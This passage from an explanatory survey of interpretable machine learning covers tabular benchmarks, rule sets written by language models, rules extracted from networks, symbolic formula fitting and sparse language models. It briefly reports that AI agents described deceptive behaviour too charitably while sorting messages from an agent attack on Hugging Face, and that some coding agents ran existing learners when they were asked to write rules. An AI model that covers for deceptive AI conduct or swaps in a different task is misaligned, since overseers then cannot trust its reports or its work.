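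Rudin suspects that large, varied sets of good models are common, because different algorithms often perform equally well on the same data, but she warns that the simple models in these sets may be hard to find. Even if she is right, the argument supports only the weaker reading of the transparent box problem. It relies on good models that disagree with each other, so the readable model will often disagree with the network about individual cases.

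### Comparisons on tables of data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 methods on 216 tabular datasets. On the 137 with a numerical target, explainable boosting machines (additive models that learn their curves from many small trees) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. On the 79 with a yes/no target, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. The researchers count all 16 methods as interpretable, so these results can't show what people lose by avoiding black boxes. However, the paper cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against such a trade-off.

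*XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes (a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network) with two simple models (logistic regression and a decision tree) on seven datasets. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The best black box beat the better simple model on every dataset, by 1.5 to 4.2 points on five and by 9.8 and 19.0 on the other two.

The neural network alone had a smaller lead, of 0.9 to 2.6 points on five datasets and 18.4 on a sixth. Logistic regression beat it by 0.8 points on the seventh. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.2 points, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The paper promotes a new neural model and compares it with old simple models. Rudin has objected to comparisons of this kind, because the performance of a 1984 tree algorithm is little evidence of what a modern interpretable learner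 could do.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin.

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data, but this now looks out of date. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, a neural network took first place with a rating of 1569, ahead of the best boosted ensemble at 1532. In *TabAbax* (2026), which reports results for 99 methods on the same benchmark, neural networks trained in advance on other tables hold the top places.

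These ratings use the Elo system from chess, which is based on how often one method beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of the time. By the same formula, the 37-point lead in TabArena corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. Because the margin of a win can be tiny, TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's on each dataset. For the first-placed network the average was 6.4%, so if its error on some task were 20%, the best method's might be 18.7%. The leading entries are all networks or ensembles, and their ratings don't show how far behind a readable model would be.

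On tabular data, a transparent model often scores a few points lower than an opaque one, and occasionally much lower. A bank can measure the gap on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

### Images, sound and free text

Rudin and colleagues distinguish tables from raw data, in which a single pixel, bit or word isn't useful on its own. In a table, the column "savings" means the same thing for every applicant, but the pixel in row 120 and column 85 of a photograph might show a dog's ear, or the sky if the camera moves slightly. A rule such as "if this pixel is dark, it is a dog" is therefore easy to read but useless. Using only a few rules doesn't help, since nobody would understand an image better from five of its pixels. Sound has the same problem, because one second at telephone quality consists of 8,000 numbers that mean nothing separately.

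Words are better units for rules than pixels are, and a rule that looks for "free prize" may catch much spam. But a word's meaning depends on the words around it. "Good" counts in favour of a film, except in phrases such as "not good" or "if only the script had been as good".

Rudin accepts that neural networks have a clear advantage on images. She proposes keeping the network but making it compare parts of an image with typical examples.

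Another approach is to write better features first. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses a language model to write short functions that turn an image or text into numbers, which a decision tree then tests. For handwritten digits, one function might count closed loops, which separates an 8 from a 1. People can inspect both the functions and the tree, and the system starts from the same pixels as a network would. This should work best for features that people know how to define in code, such as closed loops, and less well for a wolf's muzzle, which nobody can define briefly in terms of pixels.

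### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write the whole predictor. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER that does this one rule at a time:

1. CLIPPER gives the language model a sample of up to 100 labelled cases.
2. The language model writes one rule as a short Python function.
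3. CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training data and keeps it if it helps.
4. Cases that the rules so far get wrong receive more weight, which makes them likelier to appear in the next sample.

Each rule gets a weight based on how well it separates the classes. To classify a new case, the program starts with a default value, adds the weight of each rule that applies, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. With a default of −0.4, a single matching rule with a weight of 0.55 is enough for a "yes". The program doesn't use the language model to make these predictions.

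The alternative is to have a language model classify every case itself, but it may judge some cases badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. It used AI agents to help write simple text patterns for sorting the attackers' messages. Kumar and colleagues point out that these agents could have sorted the messages directly, but METR had found that they tended to describe deceptive behaviour too charitably.

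On seven tabular datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared the language model with a conventional search for rules. The figures are average error rates:

| Training cases | Language model, one rule at a time | Language model, all at once | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
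| 2,000 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

The language model did better than the conventional search with little training data, but worse with more. When CLIPPER's prompt also included the best single test the conventional search had found for each feature, CLIPPER had lower error than that search at eight of nine training sizes. Its advantage was largest on text. On five tasks of detecting spam or judging the tone of reviews, its error with 750 training cases was 16.4%, against 26.0% for the conventional search using the same kind of word tests.

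Background knowledge explains part of CLIPPER's advantage over the conventional search. When the researchers replaced the names of datasets, columns and categories with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error on tabular data with 250 cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Some of that knowledge could be memory of well-known datasets, so they also tested CLIPPER on a text dataset whose labels appeared after the language model's training ended. Its error was still lower than the conventional search's, at 6.9% against 8.4%.

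These programs aren't opaque just because an opaque system wrote them. Their output depends only on the code, which anyone can read, just as the loan rule is equally clear whether a banker or an algorithm proposed it. Such a program meets the first condition for a solution, since it uses the same inputs as a network would. It also meets the third, that the whole logic is open, as long as the code doesn't call another opaque model. This needs to be checked because, when Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, several tried to download and run existing learners instead of writing rules.

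CLIPPER's accuracy is less certain. The main comparisons are with other interpretable learners, so they don't show that it matches the best black box, and its programs are not meant to be equivalent to any network. Whether people can use the programs is also untested. The models had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, which is short enough to read. But some rules for text use regular expressions, a compact pattern notation that many readers would find cryptic.

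When a language model writes the rules, its opacity matters most when someone asks why a rule is there. CORELS can prove that its rule list is the best by a stated measure. A language model gives no such guarantee, and because Kumar and colleagues did not fix its random settings, another run on the same data could produce different rules. The model could give a reason for each rule if asked, but that reason might be unrelated to how it produced the rule.

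A function's name can be as misleading as the label of a "wolf's muzzle" detector that responds to snow. For example, a language model could write a function called `has_kidney_disease` that only checks whether a medical note contains the word "creatinine", the name of a substance that doctors measure in routine blood tests. But a reader who knows some Python can find this mistake by reading one line.

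## Symbolic models extracted from deep networks or built into them

Exact conversion only partly supports the fifth premise. Many ReLU networks have an equivalent decision tree, but even a small network's tree can have millions of nodes. Researchers who want something shorter usually give up exact agreement and extract rules that approximate the network. Others replace parts of a network with formulas, or design the network so that people can read some or all of it.

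### Trees trained on a network's answers

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and trains a global surrogate, usually a decision tree or a set of rules, on the network's outputs.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a network in this way to train a more readable classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each test in their soft decision tree uses the whole image. It multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

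probability of going right = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each of the ten digits, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. Because the probability of reaching each leaf changes smoothly with the weights, gradient-based training can adjust all the tests together, whereas an ordinary tree learner picks them one at a time.

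Frosst and Hinton trained one tree on the true labels and another on targets that combined the labels with a network's predictions. The combined targets contain more information. The label for a badly written 3 is just "3", but the network might also give 8 a probability of 20%, which tells the tree that the two digits look alike. Both trees used eight tests per image:

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes per 10,000 images |
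|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% | 79 |
| Tree trained with the network's predictions | 96.76% | 324 |
| Tree trained on the labels alone | 94.45% | 555 |

The network's predictions closed about half of the gap, but the improved tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. They helped less on a dataset of printed-letter measurements, where they raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%. The group of networks that supplied the predictions reached 95.9%.

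People can learn something from such a tree. In a smaller tree, an image of the weights of one test near the bottom shows that the test responds to ink in the two places where a 3 would have to be closed to make an 8. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the first test separated games with pieces at the edges from games played in the centre. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a decision that takes eight tests uses more than 6,000 weights, too many for anyone to work through by hand in a reasonable time.

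*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, a 2018 paper, made a similar comparison with a network that was 99.25% accurate on MNIST. Trees trained on the network's scores beat trees trained on the labels at every depth tested.

### Rules extracted from the hidden layers

A decompositional method looks inside the network, at its weights or at its activations, which are the numbers that the neurons output for a particular case. ECLAIRE, a method that Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, works in four steps:

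1. It runs the training cases through the network and records the activations of every hidden layer, along with the network's answers.
2. For each hidden layer, a standard learner finds rules that predict the answer from the activations. One might be "if neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 9 is below 0.2, approve".
3. Nobody knows what neurons 4 and 9 stand for, so ECLAIRE checks which training cases meet both conditions. It then learns rules that predict this from the original features, such as "if income is above 30,000 and debt is below 5,000".
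4. It collects the translated rules from all the layers in one set. The rules that apply to a new case vote on the answer.

Earlier methods translated each condition on a neuron separately. If each of two conditions turns into ten rules, combining them gives a hundred, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. ECLAIRE avoids this by translating the conditions together.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a pedagogical method and with rules learned from the true labels. These are the accuracies, with the average number of rules in brackets:

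| Task | Network | Rules from labels | Pedagogical rules | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two features high? | 96.6% | 52.6% (1) | 52.6% (1) | 91.8% (87) |
| Breast cancer, molecular subtype | 97.9% | 91.1% (18) | 92.7% (22) | 94.1% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 91.2% | 89.7% (8) | 87.9% (13) | 88.9% (30) |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 86.3% | 81.6% (33) | 82.8% (58) | 84.6% (396) |
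| Printed letters | 95.0% | 63.1% (469) | 60.8% (468) | 64.9% (1,842) |

The first task repeats the warning light with two switches and adds eight irrelevant features. The greedy learner found no benefit in any first test, so it gave the same answer for every case, even when it was trained on the network's answers. ECLAIRE did much better because the network's hidden layers already combined the two relevant features. Two rules describe the function perfectly ("the first is high and the second is low", and the reverse), but ECLAIRE used 87 and still got 8% of cases wrong.

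The results for tissue type are less impressive than they look, because 91.3% of the tumours belonged to one type. A model that always predicted that type would be slightly more accurate than the network. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case of one type above a random case of the other. The network scored 88.4% and ECLAIRE 77.4%.

On the printed letters, the best extracted rules were 30 percentage points less accurate than the network. They were hardly better than rules learned without the network, and about four times as numerous. That result required a modified version of ECLAIRE that learned some rules directly from the input features.

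Reading a network's internals can help more if the network happens to work like a decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns such a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network's activations encode the tree's intermediate steps, such as whether an applicant has an income but no clean record. An ordinary trained network may not do this.

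### When the network is wrong

A tree meant to explain a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, while a tree meant to replace it should avoid them. Frosst and Hinton train their tree on targets that combine the network's predictions with the true labels, so whenever the network is wrong, the targets push the tree both to reproduce the mistake and to avoid it.

The conflict hardly matters on MNIST, because accuracy and fidelity can differ only on cases that the network gets wrong. The network misclassified 0.79% of the images, so the distilled tree's fidelity must be within 0.79 points of its accuracy. Frosst and Hinton don't report the tree's fidelity, but it must therefore be between 95.97% and 97.55%.

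The same limit points to a probable error in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results for a sixth task, from particle physics. They report 97.9% accuracy for the network, and 91.4% accuracy and 94.6% fidelity for the rules. The rules' accuracy and fidelity differ by 3.2 points, so if all three figures come from the same test cases, the network must have been wrong at least 3.2% of the time. But an accuracy of 97.9% means it was wrong only 2.1% of the time.

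Researchers also must choose between accuracy and fidelity when they shorten a rule set. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted 14 rules from a network that classified breast tumours with 94% accuracy. The rules were 89% accurate. Removing three raised this to 92%, and a four-rule version was also 92% accurate. On a diabetes dataset, the network was 77% accurate, the 31 extracted rules reached 72%, and eight rules were enough for 73%.

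The short versions are easier to read, but Alsowail and colleagues removed rules because doing so raised accuracy. A rule that lowers accuracy may correctly reproduce a mistake of the network, in which case removing it makes the explanation worse. The 92% may also be too high. The researchers tried all 469 ways of removing one, two or three of the original 14 rules, and they seem to have compared them on the same test cases they used for the final result.

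### Replacing parts of a network with formulas

SymTorch, a program by Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), looks for formulas instead of rules, one part of a network at a time. The user picks a component and runs sample data through the network while SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs. An evolutionary search then finds formulas that fit these records, with a separate formula for each output. The user can replace the component with the formulas and continue training the rest of the network.

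The search returns several formulas of increasing length, and SymTorch has to pick one. By default, it chooses the formula with the highest value of

(fall in the logarithm of the error) ÷ (increase in length)

relative to the next shorter formula. Suppose two extra symbols reduce the error from 0.1 to 0.001, and three more reduce it to 0.0009. The first step scores ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, and the second only about 0.04, so SymTorch stops after the first.

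Tan and colleagues trained networks on systems of interacting particles, then fitted formulas to the networks' components. They recovered the correct force law for all four systems they tried, including a spring and a force that falls with the square of the distance. A search on the raw data failed to find the laws. In these networks, one component calculates the force between two particles and another combines the forces. If each component has a thousand candidate formulas, fitting them separately means considering 2,000 candidates, while searching for both formulas at once means considering a million pairs.

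They also recovered exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillation from networks trained on only ten data points. However, the training penalised these networks for violating the relevant physical equation, so the formulas were solutions to equations that the researchers already had.

A third experiment used data from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, in which small initial differences grow quickly. The network made the best predictions on the one trajectory used for training, but the fitted formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new trajectories, apparently because the network had fit its training data too closely. The formulas did not match the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates. They would be more useful than the network for predicting the system, but a poor guide to the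 network's mistakes on new trajectories.

All these problems are governed by short laws, and the researchers designed the networks so that one component had to learn a single compact function. Tan and colleagues warn that an ordinary network may spread a function over several components, making the function hard to extract. They also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues (2025) in which networks predicted planetary orbits accurately. But the formulas fitted to those predictions implied different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

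A formula can also be as hard to read as the network. SymTorch can fit a formula to a network's behaviour around a single case, as LIME does with a linear model. For one person in an income dataset, the formula was a fraction with nine coded features inside nested brackets. A reader can calculate its value but would struggle to interpret it.

### AND-OR interactions

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) make the much broader claim that a small number of symbolic interactions can express the inference logic of many kinds of network, including language models. These are the effects that Ren and colleagues used in 2024, which apply either when all the parts in a set are visible (AND) or when at least one is (OR).

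If one list of interactions reproduced the network's answers to all inputs, it would be a global symbolic model. But as in the 2024 work, the guarantee covers only masked versions of one input. Let x be that input, v the network's score for a chosen answer, and h the sum of the effects that count. The method finds effects such that

|h(x′) − v(x′)| ≤ ε for every masked version x′ of x

where ε is a small tolerance. Take the sentence "The plot was thin but the acting was superb". Masking words can produce "The plot was thin" but never a sentence that contains "dull". To explain a review with that word, a researcher has to run the network on the masked versions of the new review and calculate a new set of effects. The network is therefore still needed for every new input, and the result is local.

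Within that limit, the explanations are short and accurate. The researchers chose ten patches from each image, or ten words or phrases from each text. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 of the roughly 2,000 possible interactions had a noticeable effect. The 100 strongest explained 99.7% of the variation in the network's scores across the masked versions.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for this. They derive a limit on the number of strong interactions for networks whose average confidence rises steadily and smoothly as more parts become visible. The limit depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel out. They measured this cancellation in real networks but did not derive it.

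Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for a more general explanation is that the same interactions recur across examples. They divided 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and listed the 100 most frequent strong interactions. The list covered 83.0% of the strong interactions in an average photograph. For 100 models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. But each list covers only one category, with parts that people marked by hand, and the researchers seem to have tested it on the same examples they built it from. It also records which parts interact but not how strongly they interact in a new example, so it cannot predict the network's output. They write that their explanation is "not fully equivalent" to the network's function.

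### Networks that recognise concepts

Many neurosymbolic systems keep an ordinary network for recognising concepts and make only the final decision readable, as the image classifier by Bennetot and colleagues does. Suppose such a system has to tell bicycles from motorbikes by adding up a weight for each part that the network recognises. Here is what might happen to a photograph of a bicycle:

| Step | Result | Can a reader follow it? |
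|---|---|---|
| The camera records the image | A grid of pixels | Yes, but single pixels mean little |
| The network processes the pixels | Activations in many layers | No |
| The network reports the parts | Wheels, handlebars and pedals, but no engine | The list is readable, but the reason for each entry is not |
| The readable model adds up the weights | Bicycle 6, motorbike 2 | Yes |
| The system picks the higher score | "Bicycle" | Yes |

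The weights for the fourth step could look like this:

| Part | Bicycle | Motorbike |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | +1 | +1 |
| Handlebars | +2 | +2 |
| Pedals | +3 | −1 |
| Engine | −4 | +4 |

If the network fails to detect the pedals and wrongly detects an engine, the scores become −1 and 7, and the system outputs "motorbike". A reader can see that the engine determined the answer, and can check the photograph to see that there isn't one. This is an advantage over a plain network, but the reader still can't find out why the network detected an engine. Even a correct list may be misleading, because of reasoning shortcuts and concept leakage.

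Bennetot and colleagues describe the accuracy of their system as close to that of existing image models.

The opaque part can also come last. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents DeepIn, which starts with a readable table of weights that selects features and combines them into a few sums. An ordinary deep network then processes the sums. If the weights for an applicant's address are all zero, a bank could use the table to show that the address has no influence. The table would not explain how the remaining features lead to a decision.

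### Networks that are rule sets

A network can avoid having an opaque part if its designers restrict what every neuron can do. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, built a two-layer network called DR-Net in which each neuron of the first layer is a rule. Its inputs are yes/no facts, with numbers converted into questions such as "is the applicant 50 or younger?". A neuron computes

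(weighted sum of the inputs) − (sum of its positive weights) + 1

and switches on only if the result is exactly 1.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2.3 for income, 1.9 for a clean record, −0.7 for existing debts and zero for everything else. For an applicant with income, a clean record and no debts, the result is 2.3 + 1.9 − 4.2 + 1 = 1, so the neuron switches on. Without income the result would be −1.3, and with debts it would be 0.3, both too low to switch the neuron on. The neuron therefore stands for "income and clean record and no debts". Any other weights with the same signs would give the same rule, so the sizes of the weights don't affect the trained network's answers, unlike in the original loan neuron.

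The second layer outputs "yes" if any selected rule applies. During training, a penalty on the number of rules and conditions keeps the rule set short. The trained network gives the same output as the rules on every possible input, so nobody has to extract rules from it or measure their fidelity.

Qiao and colleagues compared DR-Net with an ordinary six-layer network. The rule counts below are estimates from the complexity figures they report:

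| Dataset | DR-Net | Ordinary network | Approximate size of the rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 84.4% | 87.1% | 18 rules with 5 conditions each |
| Income of US adults | 83.0% | 84.3% | 6 rules with 14 conditions each |
| Credit risk (HELOC) | 69.7% | 70.6% | 2 rules with 6 conditions each |

On a fourth dataset, of house prices, the reported gap was about three points. The differences for income and credit risk were small, and the credit results varied by more than three points between test runs.

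ECLAIRE's 396 rules for the MAGIC telescope data were 84.6% accurate. DR-Net achieved almost exactly the same accuracy with about a twentieth as many rules. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared and divided the data differently. But at least on this task, restricting the network before training produced a much shorter model than translating an ordinary network afterwards.

DR-Net is a good example of a transparent design, but it is weak evidence that deep networks in general have readable equivalents. It has only two layers, and its rules are easy to interpret only if each input feature means something on its own. Rules from a DR-Net for photographs would be hard to interpret because they would refer to individual pixels.

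### Language models

Tan and colleagues also used SymTorch to replace parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers, mainly to make it faster. Each layer contains an attention mechanism and a block of ordinary neurons, and the researchers replaced only the blocks.

Each block receives 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for the search. The researchers therefore compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, so that eight formulas could replace a block. They measured the damage as perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the words of a real text higher probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. For comparison, they also removed the same blocks without replacing them:

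| Blocks replaced or removed | Perplexity with formulas | Perplexity with blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 51.6 |

Replacing one block with formulas avoided only about a fifth of the damage caused by removing it, and replacing ten avoided about half. Those ten blocks were the easiest to replace. Replacing just the model's second block raised the perplexity by almost 2,000.

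Most of the loss came from the compression, not the formulas, so better compression might help. It would not make the formulas meaningful, because their variables are mixtures of 1,536 unnamed numbers. The attention mechanisms are also unchanged.

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave to simple arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and converting temperatures, the correct formula was among the candidates, but SymTorch's selection rule picked a more complicated one that also fitted some of the model's errors. For counting the 1s in a string of six digits, the search did not find the correct formula. Each formula describes the model's answers to one type of question, which is a tiny part of what the model can do.

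Other researchers try to make language models transparent without symbolic rules. In 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which trains a replacement model that uses many features instead of the original blocks of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. For a single prompt, the researchers can make the match exact by keeping the original attention patterns and adding a correction for whatever the features miss. This exact version is local, like the AND-OR explanations, and includes a correction that nobody can interpret.

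OpenAI took a different approach the same year and trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model easier to trace. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers isolated the parts responsible, which were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The sparse models were trained from scratch, so they had no original behaviour to reproduce. They were far less capable than the leading models.

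None of these projects has produced a symbolic equivalent of a frontier language model, and their developers do not claim otherwise. The exact conversions into trees do not cover attention, and SymTorch left attention unchanged even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Companies also keep the weights of most frontier models secret, so outside researchers can query these models and fit rules to their answers, but cannot use methods that require access to the models' internals.
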